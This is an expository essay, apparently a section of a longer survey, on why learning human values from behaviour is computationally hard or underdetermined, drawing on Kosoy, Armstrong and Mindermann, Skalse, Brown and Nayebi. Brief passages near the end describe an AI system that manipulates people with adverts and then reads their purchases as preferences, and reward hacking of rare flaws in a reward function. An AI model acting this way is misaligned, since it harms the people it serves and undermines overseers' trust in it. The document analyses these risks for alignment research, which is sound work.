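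Some algorithms make random choices and are occasionally wrong, but repeated runs can make errors rare. If an algorithm answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 2/3 on every input, the majority answer from 100 independent runs is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms solve in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm of this kind for finding the most probable explanation would put every NP problem in BPP. Most theorists believe that BPP equals P, in which case P would equal NP. Wareham drew the same conclusion for learning from demonstration.

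An algorithm could instead fail on a few inputs and always be right on the rest. Wareham showed that if the number of failures among inputs of length n never exceeds some fixed power of n, then P = NP. One way to see this is to reorder the days in the record. Ten days can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and the same policies fit all of them. If an algorithm fails on at most a million inputs of that length, the machine can try more than two million of the orders and take the majority answer, which must be right.

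This theorem excludes very little. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ inputs of 100 binary digits. An algorithm that failed on one in a billion would fail on more than 10²¹ inputs, whereas 100⁵ is only 10¹⁰. The theorem therefore does not rule out an algorithm that is right on all but a billionth of inputs. Whether that would be good enough depends on whether real records of behaviour fall into the remaining billionth, which we cannot determine by counting inputs.

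Wareham's result about the size of policies also allows some approximation. No fast algorithm always comes within a fixed factor of the smallest policy, unless P = NP. But in the example of the days in a coat, a machine can keep adding the one-feature rule that covers the most remaining days. For a record of 1,000 days, this never uses more than about seven and a half times the minimum number of rules.

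### When sampling works

Before she has seen the office worker do anything, his colleague can use simulation to estimate how likely he is to turn down a party. She repeatedly draws a combination of wants at random from her prior and works out what he would do. About 10,000 simulations are enough to estimate the probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many wants he has.

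Working backwards from what he did is harder, because she can use only the simulations that match it. If his behaviour had a probability of one in 1,000, she needs about 1,000 simulations to get one she can use. If she saw 20 actions that each had a probability of one half, she needs about a million. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) lists this method as tractable when the observations were fairly probable and the permitted error is not too small. The colleague can estimate any posterior probability to within one half by always answering 0.5. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, without such restrictions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller error unless P = NP.

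She can waste less by keeping every simulation and weighting it by the probability of the actions she saw. Suppose no action is more than twice as probable under some wants as under others. After ten actions, the largest weight is at most 1,024 times the smallest, and a computer can draw enough samples to compensate. After 100 actions, the ratio can reach 10³⁰, and nearly all the samples may have almost no effect on the estimate. Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that probabilities can be estimated efficiently if there are few observations and none of them depends too strongly on the unknowns. Sampling is therefore difficult when the record of actions is long and informative. Redrawing the samples as evidence comes in, as SIPS does, often helps, but the 1993 theorem covers that method too. Dagum and Luby's result concerns estimating the probability of a given answer, but Abdelbar and colleagues'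 theorem implies that finding the best combination stays hard under the same kind of bound.

The number of samples needed also depends on how one-sided the answer is. Kwisthout analysed the simplest case, in which the observer has no evidence yet and only wants to know whether one yes-or-no variable is more likely true than false. Answering correctly with 95% confidence takes about 150 samples if the true probability is 0.6, about 15,000 if it is 0.51, and 1.5 million if it is 0.501. These numbers don't depend on the network's treewidth. But if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no general method for networks of high treewidth can efficiently find even an explanation that is nearly as probable as the best, similar to it, or close to it in rank.

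Kwisthout and van Rooij give an example of a problem that is intractable to solve exactly but feasible to approximate by sampling. Suppose the colleague doesn't know whether the office worker was tired on each of 30 evenings, which leaves about a billion possible patterns. She looks for the wants that are the best explanation under the largest number of these patterns. Finding them exactly is intractable even in networks of low treewidth. But she can pick a few patterns at random, find the best explanation for each with the bag-by-bag method, and take a vote. If the same wants are the best explanation under 90% of the patterns, a vote over 11 randomly chosen patterns gives the wrong answer about three times in 10,000.

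The vote answers a slightly different question from the original because it counts every pattern equally, however improbable. It also requires that tiredness seldom changes which explanation is best. Kwisthout and van Rooij knew of no experiment confirming this for human reasoning, though some theoretical work suggested it. They concluded that approximation can help with intractability but does not always remove it. In their view, anyone who appeals to approximation should define which kind they mean, prove that it is feasible when certain parameters are small, and give evidence that those parameters are small in real life.

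Approximate methods often perform well, as AssistanceZero does with its houses. Kwisthout and colleagues, like Wareham, attribute such successes to restrictions on the inputs. For example, if the inputs are networks with low treewidth, exact inference is feasible too. *When Can Predictive Brains be Truly Bayesian?* (Blokpoel, Kwisthout and van Rooij, 2012) questions a related claim by the philosopher Andy Clark, that a brain that works by constantly correcting its predictions can do Bayesian inference tractably.

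The defence also faces a philosophical difficulty. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes*, asks what it means for a mind to approximate one computation by carrying out another, and finds problems with three possible answers. An engineer can avoid this question by measuring how often a machine's answers are right, but only where someone knows the right answers.

### A preference behind a code

The reductions so far show that some hard cases exist, but they don't give a way to produce them. In *IRL is hard*, Kosoy (2016) constructed a case in which a machine fails to learn a single yes-or-no preference, even though the person and her surroundings are both easy to compute.

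Suppose a woman prefers either tea or coffee, and a machine watches her to find out which. In each round she faces two closed boxes, each holding a voucher for one of the drinks. She knows what is in both, opens one, and leaves the other shut. Before each round, a host who knows her preference secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the host puts a different voucher in each box, and she opens the box with the voucher for the drink she prefers. If it lands tails, the host puts a voucher for the drink she likes less in both boxes, and she opens one at random.

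| She prefers | Hidden coin | Vouchers | The machine sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Heads | Tea and coffee | Tea |
| Tea | Tails | Coffee and coffee | Coffee |
| Coffee | Heads | Tea and coffee | Coffee |
| Coffee | Tails | Tea and tea | Tea |

Whichever drink she prefers, the machine observes tea in half the rounds and coffee in the other half. If it could also check the other box, one round would be enough to identify her preference. Two different vouchers would mean that she chose the drink she likes, and two identical vouchers would mean that she likes the drink not shown on them.

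With real boxes, the machine would simply lack information. Kosoy replaced them with public-key encryption, so that the machine has all the information it needs but can't use it. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only someone with the matching private key can decrypt it quickly. The scheme Kosoy assumed turns each string of n binary digits into a different string of the same length. A round then goes as follows:

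1. The host creates two pairs of keys and publishes the two public ones.
2. The woman picks two random strings, x₁ and x₂, encrypts each with one of the keys, and publishes the results.
3. The host decrypts both strings, tosses the hidden coin, and publishes two more strings, t₁ and t₂. Each of these marks some positions in the corresponding x. An odd number of 1s in the marked positions means tea, and an even number means coffee. The host chooses t₁ and t₂ at random from those that produce the vouchers the coin requires.
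4. The woman works out both vouchers and publishes one of her two strings. Anyone can encrypt it again to check that it is genuine.

For example, if x₁ is 1011 and t₁ marks the second and third positions, the marked digits are 0 and 1. They include one 1, so the voucher is for tea. The woman gets one point for publishing a genuine string and another if it stands for her favourite drink, and she averages 1.5 points a round.

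Every public message looks random to the machine. The encrypted strings are random because x₁ and x₂ are random and each has its own encrypted form. The strings t₁ and t₂ would reveal something only to someone who could tell whether the marked digits of the hidden x contain an odd number of 1s. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that guessing this noticeably better than chance is as hard as decrypting x. A polynomial-time machine that watches any polynomial number of rounds therefore does at most negligibly better than one that ignores the woman. A computer with unlimited time could try every string and learn her preference from the first round.

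The machine has only one goal variable to infer, with two values. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem that inference is tractable when there are few goals with few values, because that theorem assumes the observer sees every state and action, and here the coin and the unpublished string are hidden. The receiver's problem is hard for the same kind of reason, since the observer has to account for things she can't see and isn't trying to infer.

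### Conditions for the result

The construction needs secure public-key encryption, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If public-key encryption were impossible but some functions were easy to compute and hard to reverse, Kosoy could recover the result only with an environment that is itself hard to compute. The host must also know what the woman prefers and arrange her options accordingly, which rarely happens when people choose drinks.

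The woman must not send signals, either. Whenever both vouchers are for the wrong drink, she can open either box, and she could use that choice to tell the machine something. Kosoy's full version therefore includes an adversary. The woman loses a point if the adversary correctly predicts the parity of certain digits in her encrypted messages, or which string she will publish when neither string stands for her favourite drink. Her best strategy is then to choose at random.

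One commenter suggested that she could give up one round's points to announce her preference. Kosoy agreed that a patient person would do this, but doubted that it would help with human values. Kosoy's reasons were that people would have to watch the machine and adapt their signals to it, and that they can't state their preferences formally. That objection is fair for complicated values, but not for the example, where the message is one word long.

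The result also depends on who is playing. If the machine plays, it picks both strings and can read both vouchers. The first time the coin lands tails, both vouchers are for the same drink, and the machine can infer that the woman prefers the other. The host can prevent this by acting as if the coin had landed heads whenever the machine plays, since one voucher of each kind reveals nothing. But a host who can't tell the machine from the woman has to treat them alike, and the chance that ten rounds pass without tails is then only one in 1,024.

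Kosoy proposed to turn this weakness into a general method. The machine would switch at random between acting as if the person had one preference, acting as if she had the other, handing control to her, and following its own best guess. If the environment's response depended only on the actions taken, and not on which of these modes produced them, the machine could compare what happens in each case. Kosoy expected this to work in arbitrary environments but only sketched the argument, and acknowledged that real environments always respond at least slightly to who is acting. A social media account that either a person or a machine might be running nearly meets the condition.

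### Are the hard cases typical?

Several commenters thought the construction had little relevance to ordinary learning. One remarked that it is no surprise that a hostile environment can hurt you. Another argued that computational complexity is an obstacle in practice only when someone makes a problem hard on purpose, as in cryptography. Solvers handle many useful logic formulas, and good approximate routes are enough for a travelling salesman.

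Kosoy replied that complexity gets in people's way all the time. A device that quickly solved every formula would almost fully automate engineering design and theorem proving, and solve protein folding. The last two examples are weaker now than in 2016, because worst-case hardness turned out to be a poor guide to what was possible in those fields. AI systems have learned to predict the structures of many proteins and have proved important open conjectures, without any fast algorithm that solves every formula.

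In both fields, though, people can check the results, by verifying a proof with a computer or measuring a protein in a laboratory. Explanations of behaviour are harder to check. Kwisthout reports a proof by Bodlaender and colleagues that it is NP-hard to find a more probable explanation than a given one. An observer can compare her explanation with what the person does next, but a wrong explanation can also fit. In Kosoy's example, a machine wrongly infers that the woman prefers coffee, and everything it observes fits that inference.

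Kosoy's best reply was about average cases. Russell Impagliazzo and Levin had shown that if cryptography is possible, NP-complete problems have hard inputs that are common under some almost uniform distributions. Hard cases can therefore arise by chance as well as by deliberate design, but not every random collection of problems is hard. David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found in 1992 that random formulas with three conditions per clause are hardest when they have about 4.3 clauses per variable, and mostly easy when they have far fewer or far more. The office worker's two evenings give two clauses for five wants, or 0.4 per want. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence about where human behaviour lies on this scale.

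The two sides also disagreed about approximate answers. Kosoy argued that if the thesis that value is fragile is correct, small errors in a machine's model of human values may be catastrophic. The dinner example supports part of this, because an answer guaranteed to have near-optimal probability can still be wrong about every want. But complexity theory can't determine whether a small error about values leads to disaster, and the commenters did not discuss that question.

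The remaining dispute was about the burden of proof. A critic compared the result to "no free lunch" theorems, which use very unusual environments to show that no agent succeeds everywhere. Kosoy answered that in AI safety the burden falls on those who call the bad environments exceptional, and guessed that IRL would typically extract some, but not all, of the important information about a person's preferences. That guess is plausible, but the construction is no evidence for it. The construction proves only that, if public-key encryption is secure, no fast algorithm can be guaranteed to succeed in every efficiently computable environment. The success of practical solvers is consistent with this, but it doesn't provide a guarantee for any narrower class of environments.

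Kosoy challenged the critics to define a class of environments that leaves out the bad ones but is rich enough to contain other agents as complex as the learner. Low treewidth meets the first demand but not the second. An encryption method is a circuit, which can be written as a Bayesian network with one variable for each logical operation. If that network had low treewidth, the bag-by-bag method would quickly decrypt every message, so a secure encryption method can't have low treewidth. Neither can a world where people send one another securely encrypted messages.

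## What follows for learning human values from behaviour?

In Kosoy's construction, the public messages determine which drink the woman prefers, but no fast algorithm can work it out. In the two-state IRL example, by contrast, a computer instantly finds that the office worker values being at home at least as much as being at the office, but watching him go home every day for a century would reveal nothing more. A machine that learns values from behaviour thus faces separate limits on what behaviour can reveal, how much of it the machine must see, and how long the computation takes. The sample-size bounds for IRL concern the second limit, and the theorems on goal inference concern the third. Neither more data nor a faster algorithm can overcome the first.

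### A boy who hates candy

The mother in Blokpoel's kitchen assumed that her son was trying to get what he wanted. Without this assumption, she has other ways to explain why he put the apple aside and ate the candy bar:

| What he wants | How he chooses | What a helper should give him |
|---|---|---|
| Something sweet | He takes what he wants most | The candy bar |
| Anything but sweets | He takes what he wants least | The apple |
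| Nothing | He follows a fixed habit | Nothing in particular |

These explanations predict the same behaviour in every kitchen, so she can't choose between them by watching him for longer or somewhere else. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For every policy and every reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner may ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. Behaviour alone therefore excludes no reward function. A machine also can't avoid the risk by choosing a cautious policy. Whichever policy it chooses, there is a reward function under which that policy falls short of the best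 one by at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any reward function.

The natural reply is that the mother should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and found that this doesn't help:

1. Anyone who has programs for a planner and a reward function can compute the policy by running one on the other. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
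2. A program for the policy needs only a few more symbols to become a fixed habit with no reward. It also needs only a few more to become a reward function that gives one point for each action in the policy, paired with a planner that always takes the action with the most points.
3. These empty explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function turns the boy who likes candy into the boy who hates it, at almost no cost in length.

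Counting the program's running time as well as its length makes no difference, since a habit runs as fast as the policy does.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right explanation is much longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture may be false, since the shortest program for a person's behaviour might simulate a biased planner with a reward function. But the right explanation would then only match the empty ones in length.

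Small differences in the length of explanations matter more than the argument implies. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra binary digit, so if the two minus signs add ten digits, the explanation in which the boy hates candy starts out about a thousand times less probable. However, the number of extra digits depends on the programming language. Another language could favour that explanation just as strongly, and no later observation would correct the mistake.

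A helper needs more than correct predictions. The mother would predict the boy's behaviour perfectly under all three explanations and still not know what to give him. Physicists also divide what they observe into laws and starting conditions, but the argument does not undermine physics, because a physicist who divides them oddly can still make correct predictions.

### What the observer has to assume

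Because people often agree when they judge what others want, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions, and that a machine needs some too. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, accept this but show that the assumptions can be weaker than perfect rationality. In their framework, the observer fixes some features of the planner and uses behaviour to infer the others, such as how flexibly a doctor makes decisions or how optimistic the doctor's beliefs are.

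Observing a person's reasoning might also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice plays poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only four tens could beat. Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. She would call in either case, but someone who could read her reasoning would know what she wants. They would first have to know which of her thoughts are about the cards and which are about Bob, which is hard to establish for a brain.

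The tractability theorems for goal inference all require the observer to have already assumed how the person's goals lead to actions, because the tables in her Bayesian network encode that relationship. If she is unsure which of ten planners describes the person, she can treat the planner as one more goal variable with ten values. The search then takes about ten times as long, which is manageable, but she may never be able to tell from the data which planner is right.

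### Different rewards, same behaviour

An observer who knows exactly how a person plans still can't recover a unique reward function. For example, if the office worker's discount factor is 0.9, any rewards that fit his behaviour will still fit it after we add 9 points whenever he goes home from the office, subtract 1 for each step he stays at home, and subtract 10 whenever he leaves home for the office. If he goes home and stays there, he gains 9 points and then loses a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9. The total for every other course of action from the office is also unchanged, so he has no reason to act differently.

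This is potential shaping. It assigns any number Φ to each state, here 10 for home and 0 for the office, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. No method of estimation can detect the change, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out, because both reward functions produce exactly the same data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what other kinds of evidence leave open, even in unlimited amounts:

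| Evidence | Changes to the rewards that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any that keep the same actions best |
| Choices with a known pattern of random errors | Potential shaping, and any that keep each action's average reward the same |
| Comparisons of stretches of behaviour, with a known pattern of random errors | Only changes to rewards for impossible events |
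| The same comparisons without errors | At least a change of scale |

Errors help an observer infer how strongly people prefer one option to another, because people make worse errors less often. If the noise parameter β is 2 and someone picks tea over coffee 88% of the time, tea is worth one point more to them than coffee. If they always pick tea, the observer learns only that they prefer it. But this inference works only if people err in exactly the way the model assumes, and Skalse and colleagues note that they rarely do.

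Much of the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the machine will act in the same environment where it watched the person, but it can do great damage elsewhere. Suppose the office worker often orders a restaurant's surprise dish, which is equally likely to be fish or lamb, and his colleague infers that it is worth 5 points to him on average. Fish and lamb may be worth 5 each, or fish may be worth 10 and lamb nothing. The difference doesn't matter while the restaurant chooses the dish, but it matters when a machine has to choose what to cook for him. Skalse and colleagues proved that when rewards can depend on an action's outcome, a reward function that fits perfectly in one environment may be arbitrarily wrong in any environment where actions have different effects. In the restaurant example, asking the office worker to compare fish with lamb would resolve the ambiguity.

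Economists face the same gap when they estimate preferences from choices. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 unknown rewards, but the probabilities of a person's actions give only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the different assumptions that economists and computer scientists add to close the gap, such as restrictions that remove one unknown reward per state. The person's beliefs and discount factor may also be unknown. Someone who carries an umbrella on a dry day may hate getting wet, or may just expect rain. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which rules out the second explanation if rain is unlikely.

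People may also still be learning what to do. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who assumes only that a learner's average shortfall falls to zero over time. The observer can then work out which action the learner prefers in each state, but in general can work out nothing about how the learner ranks the others. A machine would need that ranking whenever the preferred action was unavailable. If the observer assumes that the learner errs in the way Baker describes, she gets guarantees about the rewards too, but such a learner would have to know the value of every action perfectly.

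### Do the helpful restrictions fit human values?

Once the observer has chosen a planner, computing time becomes the issue. Each of the restrictions that make goal inference feasible looks more plausible for what someone wants at the moment than for everything he values:

| Restriction | For what he wants now | For his values as a whole | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few values in play at once | Often plausible | Implausible | Judgement |
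| Few options for each value | Plausible | Only in a rough description | Judgement |
| One clearly likeliest reading | Sometimes | Doubtful | Indirect evidence |
| Sparse interactions | Plausible | Partly | Judgement |

Inferring someone's values from their behaviour can be intractable even though a single choice, such as what to have for lunch, seldom involves more than a few wants. In the proof that inferring several goals is NP-hard, each action depends on only three wants. For inference to be tractable, the total number of wants behind all the observed actions has to be small, and a machine that learns someone's values from years of choices will have to account for many.

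The number of options for each value depends on how finely one describes it. A questionnaire that rates ten broad values from 1 to 6 allows about 60 million combinations, which a computer could check in less than a tenth of a second. But a machine that learns the boy scores 5 for kindness still can't tell whether he would give the dog his last piece of candy. Each detail that makes the description more useful adds options or variables. This matters less if values come in degrees and their effects on behaviour simply add up, because a linear program can then find their strengths without listing the combinations.

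One reading of behaviour can be clearly the most likely, in the sense that helps inference, only if the observer gave that exact combination of goals a reasonable probability in advance. Indirect evidence makes it doubtful that most behaviour has one obvious reading. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risky choices, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. People's judgements of their own values also vary with the order of the questions. These studies didn't measure the probability of any combination of goals.

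Sparse interactions look more promising. Money and time connect nearly every part of a person's life, but if the colleague knew what an extra pound and an extra hour were worth to the office worker, she could often treat his job, his garden and his children's school separately. In the earlier example with ten areas of ten wants each, she had to check 10,240 combinations. If she repeats this for every pairing of 100 possible values for a pound with 100 for an hour, she has to check about 100 million, which is still easy.

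Values such as honesty and loyalty are more of a problem because they may affect all ten areas. Each value that a person either has or lacks doubles the work. At a billion combinations a second, 30 such values would take about three hours, and 50 would take about 365 years. The number of such values people have is currently a matter of judgement. Researchers could study it by asking people which wants influenced each of their decisions, drawing the resulting network and estimating its treewidth.

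### Does culture make people easier to read?

If the restrictions don't hold by nature, people may create them. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki proposed that imitation, teaching and social norms make people more alike and therefore easier to understand, a process called mindshaping. Zeppi and Blokpoel compared this proposal with the parameters of goal inference:

| What has to stay small | What might keep it small |
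|---|---|
| Observed actions | Rituals |
| Goal variables | Habits and customs that lead people to pursue few goals at a time |
| Available actions | Passing on only some behaviours to the next generation |
| 1−p | Teaching and norms that link behaviours to particular intentions |
| Values per goal variable (g) | No known mechanism |

Sharing intentions doesn't limit g, because people may share an enormous number of them. A mental process that picks out the relevant intentions would limit g, but Zeppi and Blokpoel point out that how people judge relevance is notoriously hard to explain. Every tractable case they knew of required a small g, so they concluded that mindshaping does not yet explain how people understand one another so quickly.

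The gap is smaller than Zeppi and Blokpoel thought. If p is a joint probability, a small 1−p is enough to make inference feasible without any limit on g, so a culture that made people's wants predictable in advance would suffice. Whether real cultures do this is an open question, since they analysed the concept and did not collect data on any community.

Norms can also hide values. If everyone at the firm goes to Monday's dinner because the firm expects it, the office worker's attendance is weak evidence of whether he wants to please his boss. The norm makes his behaviour easier for his colleague to predict, but she learns less about his values from it. To serve him well, a machine would have to detect the wants he suppresses to fit in.

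### Designing places that reveal goals

A designer can make people's goals easier to infer by changing the surroundings instead of the people. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) gives the example of an airport hall with one entrance and two exits, one for domestic flights and one for international flights. Passengers take the shortest route, and can walk four steps straight ahead before they have to turn towards one exit. The hall's worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps a passenger can take before the goal becomes clear, is therefore 4. One well-placed barrier reduces it to 0, so that the first step reveals the goal, without lengthening the shortest route to either exit.

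Keren and colleagues compute this number with an ordinary planning program. They give it two imaginary passengers, one heading for each exit, and have it minimise the total number of steps, minus a tiny amount for each step the two take together. These amounts add up to less than one step, so the best plan keeps the passengers together for as long as possible without a detour. To improve the design, a search program tries blocking moves anywhere on the two passengers' routes, and rejects any change that makes the shortest route to an exit longer. In tests on four kinds of planning problem, it found an improvement in 9% to 47% of cases, depending on the kind.

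A good design gives the observer actions that each reveal a goal, as the early bedtime did. But the method assumes that everyone acts optimally, that the observer sees every action, and that the designer can list the goals. It also compares goals in pairs. Ten goals make 45 pairs, but if a goal can be any combination of 20 yes-or-no wants, there are about 550 billion pairs.

A machine that controls people's surroundings can also change what they do in ways that don't serve them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. The purchases fit that conclusion, but they also fit the possibility that the adverts overrode what people wanted. Their analysis suggests that if a machine thinks people may have some easily satisfied want, it might even expect to score best by getting them to act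 on it.

### Testing whether a machine shares a person's values

Checking a machine's values can be easier than learning them. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) call a robot aligned with a person if its behaviour is optimal under the person's reward function. They first consider the case where the person knows her own reward function, the robot behaves optimally under its own, and both functions are weighted sums of the same features.

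For example, a robot on an island can either wade through one square of water or walk around it, which takes three more squares of dry ground. A person who subtracts 1 point for each square of ground and 50 for each square of water wants the robot to walk around. The robot will do so if it subtracts fewer points for three squares of ground than for one of water. A robot that subtracts 2 and 40 passes this test, although its weights differ from hers. A full test includes enough such inequalities to guarantee that the robot never prefers a worse action. The person can prepare it once and use it on any robot of this kind. In a similar island world, Brown and colleagues needed only two questions about which route the robot prefers.

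The test becomes less reliable as the assumptions weaken. If the tester can only watch which actions the robot picks, she can never be certain, since it may act differently next time. Brown and colleagues also tried the method in a driving simulator, without giving the tester an explicit reward function. They asked for preferences between pairs of drives, then built a test from the answers. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. A small pilot with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy.

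Two environments can be enough to check a rational robot in infinitely many others, if all the environments have the same states and the tester's reward function stays the same. Learning the robot's reward function instead would take a number of environments that grows with the logarithm of the number of states. But the tester must be able to build any environment she likes and see everything the robot would do in it. She also has to know what she wants, so this test can't replace value learning for people who can't write down their reward function.

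### The cost of reaching agreement

People and machines could also talk until they agree. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) analyses how much communication this takes. The model has N agents, who may be people or machines, and M objectives, each of which scores D possible situations from 0 to 1. The agents have different information about which situation they are in, and may have different prior probabilities. They exchange messages about the scores they expect and update their beliefs. They agree once the expected scores of any two agents on any objective differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1−δ.

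| Conditions | Communication, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Any method, in the worst case | At least MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| Agents who first build a common prior, with messages that each shift beliefs only gradually | At least MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits in the worst case |
| Nayebi's method, with unlimited computing power | At most MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

Here ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the minimum communication, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that developers should agree on a small set. This conclusion follows only if the number of objectives is enormous. If 20 yes-or-no wants count as 20 objectives, the minimum is 20 times the minimum for one objective. The minimum becomes unmanageable if each of the 1,048,576 combinations of those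 wants is a separate objective. The size of D may be a more serious obstacle, since 30 yes-or-no features give about a billion situations.

The guarantees become useless when computing power is limited. Even for two agents, one objective and very loose standards of agreement, Nayebi's formula allows a number of steps about 19 trillion digits long. This is an upper limit for one method, so it doesn't show that agreement must take that long. Nayebi also proved a lower limit for methods that rely on random samples, based on situations so rare that the samples miss them. If a dangerous situation has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 samples will miss it 99% of the time. The theorem shows that rare flaws in a reward function can escape notice, but not that a machine will exploit them, so it doesn't establish Nayebi's conclusion that such reward hacking is inevitable. It does support Nayebi's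 advice to concentrate tests on the most dangerous situations instead of covering all of them equally.

These bounds concern how much information Nayebi's agents must exchange, even if they have unlimited time. The difficulty in the theorems about goal inference is different, because the colleague already has all the data she needs but may lack the time to interpret it. Nayebi's agents can also work out how any given situation scores on every objective, which is what a value learner is trying to find out. Even when agents agree, they can be wrong, as when the office worker and his assistant both expect him to enjoy a dinner that he will hate.

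*The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* makes a related argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models on people's judgements. It argues that no such system can simultaneously represent diverse human values closely, use only polynomial time and data, and withstand attacks and unfamiliar conditions.

### Writing values down

Developers can avoid some of the inference by stating values in writing. OpenAI, for example, publishes a Model Spec in which it asks its models to be honest and to avoid harm. A model with this guidance doesn't have to infer from behaviour that honesty matters. It also doesn't have to work out whether people who lie value honesty but fall short of it, which behaviour alone could not reveal. A short list of written values also keeps the number of objectives small, as Nayebi recommends.

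Writing is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies. The reader has to assume that the authors meant what they wrote and weren't mistaken about what they wanted. This assumption is modest for most documents but less safe in situations the authors didn't foresee. The document also expresses what a company wants from its models, which may differ from what any particular user values.

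The main remaining problem is working out what a particular person wants in a particular case. Instructions help, because someone giving one has usually set his other goals aside for a moment and wants to convey only a few things. But instructions don't cover every case. A model also has to weigh the written values against one another, for instance when respecting someone's choice would let him harm himself. If the office worker asks an assistant to book a table for Monday's dinner, the written values rule out lying to the restaurant, but the assistant still has to guess whether he wants to sit next to his boss.
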